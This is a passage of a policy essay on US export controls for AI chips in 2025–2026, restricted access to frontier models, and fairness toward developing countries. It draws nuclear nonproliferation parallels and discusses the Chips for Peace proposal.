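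A draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, from early 2026, would have set terms for buyers based on the size of their order, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Exporters could have shipped up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips after a quick review. Larger buyers would have had to accept inspections by American officials, and an organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would also have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly already agreed to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent in America.

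Sorting by size is fairer to small countries than sorting by alliance, and inspections address a real danger. The investment requirement is harder to justify as a safety measure. An investor with money in America may have something to lose by breaking the rules, but a data centre in Texas does not stop chips in the Gulf from reaching the Chinese army. The requirement is better evidence of a commercial motive than anything in the AI Diffusion Rule. Still, it is limited evidence, because the department withdrew the draft in March and an official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

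The rule of November 2026 limits the computing power that Chinese and other embargoed companies can rent abroad. Under it, exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that officials can add more countries. The government said these five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as quoted in The Vanguard USA. It also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

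The new list fits its stated purpose better than the 2025 caps did, because it names countries through which officials think chips reach China instead of treating nearly every non-ally as a risk. The concern is serious, given the scale of chip smuggling into China. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients headquartered in the United States need no licence in the five countries if they file monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a US licence to buy chips that an American competitor in the same industrial park can import without one. American officials can punish American companies more easily, which is a valid security reason for the exemption, but the exemption also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

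Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates and reports that new restrictions on chip designers will immediately disrupt some companies in Israel, a close American partner. Both also suggest that the hierarchy doesn't simply follow wealth or loyalty.

The embargoed group raises a different problem. It consists of countries under American arms embargoes, including Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as well as Iran and North Korea. Armed violence at home is a good reason not to sell Haiti weapons, but nobody seriously expects the Haitian government to attack anyone with a frontier model. Yet a startup in Port-au-Prince faces the same chip controls as a North Korean company. The controls probably do Haiti little harm for now, because it could afford few advanced chips anyway,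 but it is hard to find a security benefit to offset that harm.

### Restricted access to the strongest models

The November rule also abolished the export control on model weights, so the companies that make the strongest American models largely decide who may use them. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave paying customers access to another version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

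Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, these limits restrict a dangerous skill and leave most of the model's other uses open. A doctor or teacher in Nigeria loses little if Astra won't write an exploit. Governments and companies that defend networks have more to lose, because they can use such a model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. An organisation without access may have to wait while others repair their systems.

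Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, can warn its government early of what attackers may soon be able to do. If AI companies choose other testers mainly from the United States and its allies, poorer countries will face the same attacks with less preparation. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company under pressure to move quickly would naturally start with organisations it already knew and trusted.

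A government that could not get a restricted American model for its own defence might use a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did in July. It might also prefer open-weight models in future because nobody could withdraw them. Giving vetted hospitals, banks and security agencies in developing countries access to the restricted models would reduce that incentive, but each new user would add another place where a thief or corrupt employee could obtain the capability.

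### Unequal effect and intent

The rules themselves are enough to show that they affect countries unequally. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Danish company could have bought chips without a fixed national limit, while a Kenyan company would have shared a quota with the rest of its country, regardless of how either planned to use the chips.

It is much harder to show that American officials meant to hold developing countries back. If that had been their aim, they would have had little reason to exempt small orders or offer to double the caps. A wish to keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries explains the rule better, including the otherwise odd decision to group Switzerland with Kenya. Officials stated this competitive aim openly, as they had with the 2022 controls on China. Developing countries lost access mostly as a side effect of competition between the United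 States and China.

Some people defend unequal controls by pointing to the nuclear record. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The United States told the UN that export controls have made missiles and chemical and biological weapons harder and more expensive to obtain. Controls don't fully explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many that could have built them relied on American protection or saw no need for them. But controls probably helped, and preventing even one nuclear war would justify a good deal of unfairness.

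That success may not carry over to AI. Making a bomb still takes rare material and large plants, but because of the falling costs Toner describes, chip limits offer little lasting protection against a group that needs only last year's AI capabilities.

The nuclear record also supports the American argument about diversion. A network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had a Malaysian factory make centrifuge parts for Libya's weapons programme and shipped them through Dubai. The factory's owners said they did not know what the parts were for. Controls that cover only suspect governments would miss such a network, so some restrictions on innocent countries are hard to avoid. This is a much stronger argument for inspections and licences in transit countries than for a single cap covering more than a hundred countries.

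China has its own reasons to present itself as the defender of developing countries. It is trying to weaken controls that bind its own companies, and every country that distrusts American suppliers is a possible customer for Chinese chips and models. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024) presents the resolution as a way to safeguard all countries' rights, but China restricts exports of critical minerals when that suits it. These interests are a reason to check China's claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. The European Commission, which has no wish to help Beijing, made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule.

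### Chips for Peace

Some proposals would keep restrictions but offer excluded countries more in return. *Chips for Peace*, a Lawfare essay by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), is one of the best known. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI developers, to share the benefits of safe AI, and to keep countries outside the group from undercutting these efforts, partly by controlling the chip supply.

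This is closer to the nuclear treaty's bargain than anything in the AI Diffusion Rule. Sharing the benefits would serve the purpose of Article IV. Regulating frontier developers would partly serve the purpose of Article VI, because the countries that hold the dangerous technology would accept limits on themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to Kenya and Poland but set no limit on what an American company could train at home. If frontier developers are a major source of catastrophic risk, that omission matters for safety as well as fairness.

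Atoms for Peace shows how sharing nuclear technology can go wrong. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose restrictions added to complaints about unequal access.

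AI offers a form of sharing that reactors did not. A company can let people use a model over the internet without giving them its weights, monitor their use, and cut them off if they misuse it. Subsidised access of this kind could bring useful medical and educational tools to poor countries without spreading the means to build frontier systems, but it would also leave those countries dependent on a foreign supplier. China and its co-sponsors asked for equipment and technology as well as their benefits, and a government that saw how quickly the United States changed its chip rules between 2025 and 2026 might not accept a service that an American president or company could switch off.

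On fairness, Kumar also argues that any conditions for access would still sort countries, and that the most powerful ones would have the most influence over the conditions. He nevertheless thinks shared governance would be an improvement, and cites the export control group that Western countries ran during the Cold War. Its replacement in 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted more countries and published its lists.

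An international inspectorate could reduce the need for national caps, because exporters would worry less about where chips might end up if inspectors could check that they had not been moved. Governments would probably accept its inspectors more readily than the American officials envisaged in the 2026 draft. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, the obvious model, inspects countries without nuclear weapons far more thoroughly than the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency with the same imbalance would inspect data centres in Malaysia and Brazil while the companies training the most capable systems went largely unchecked.
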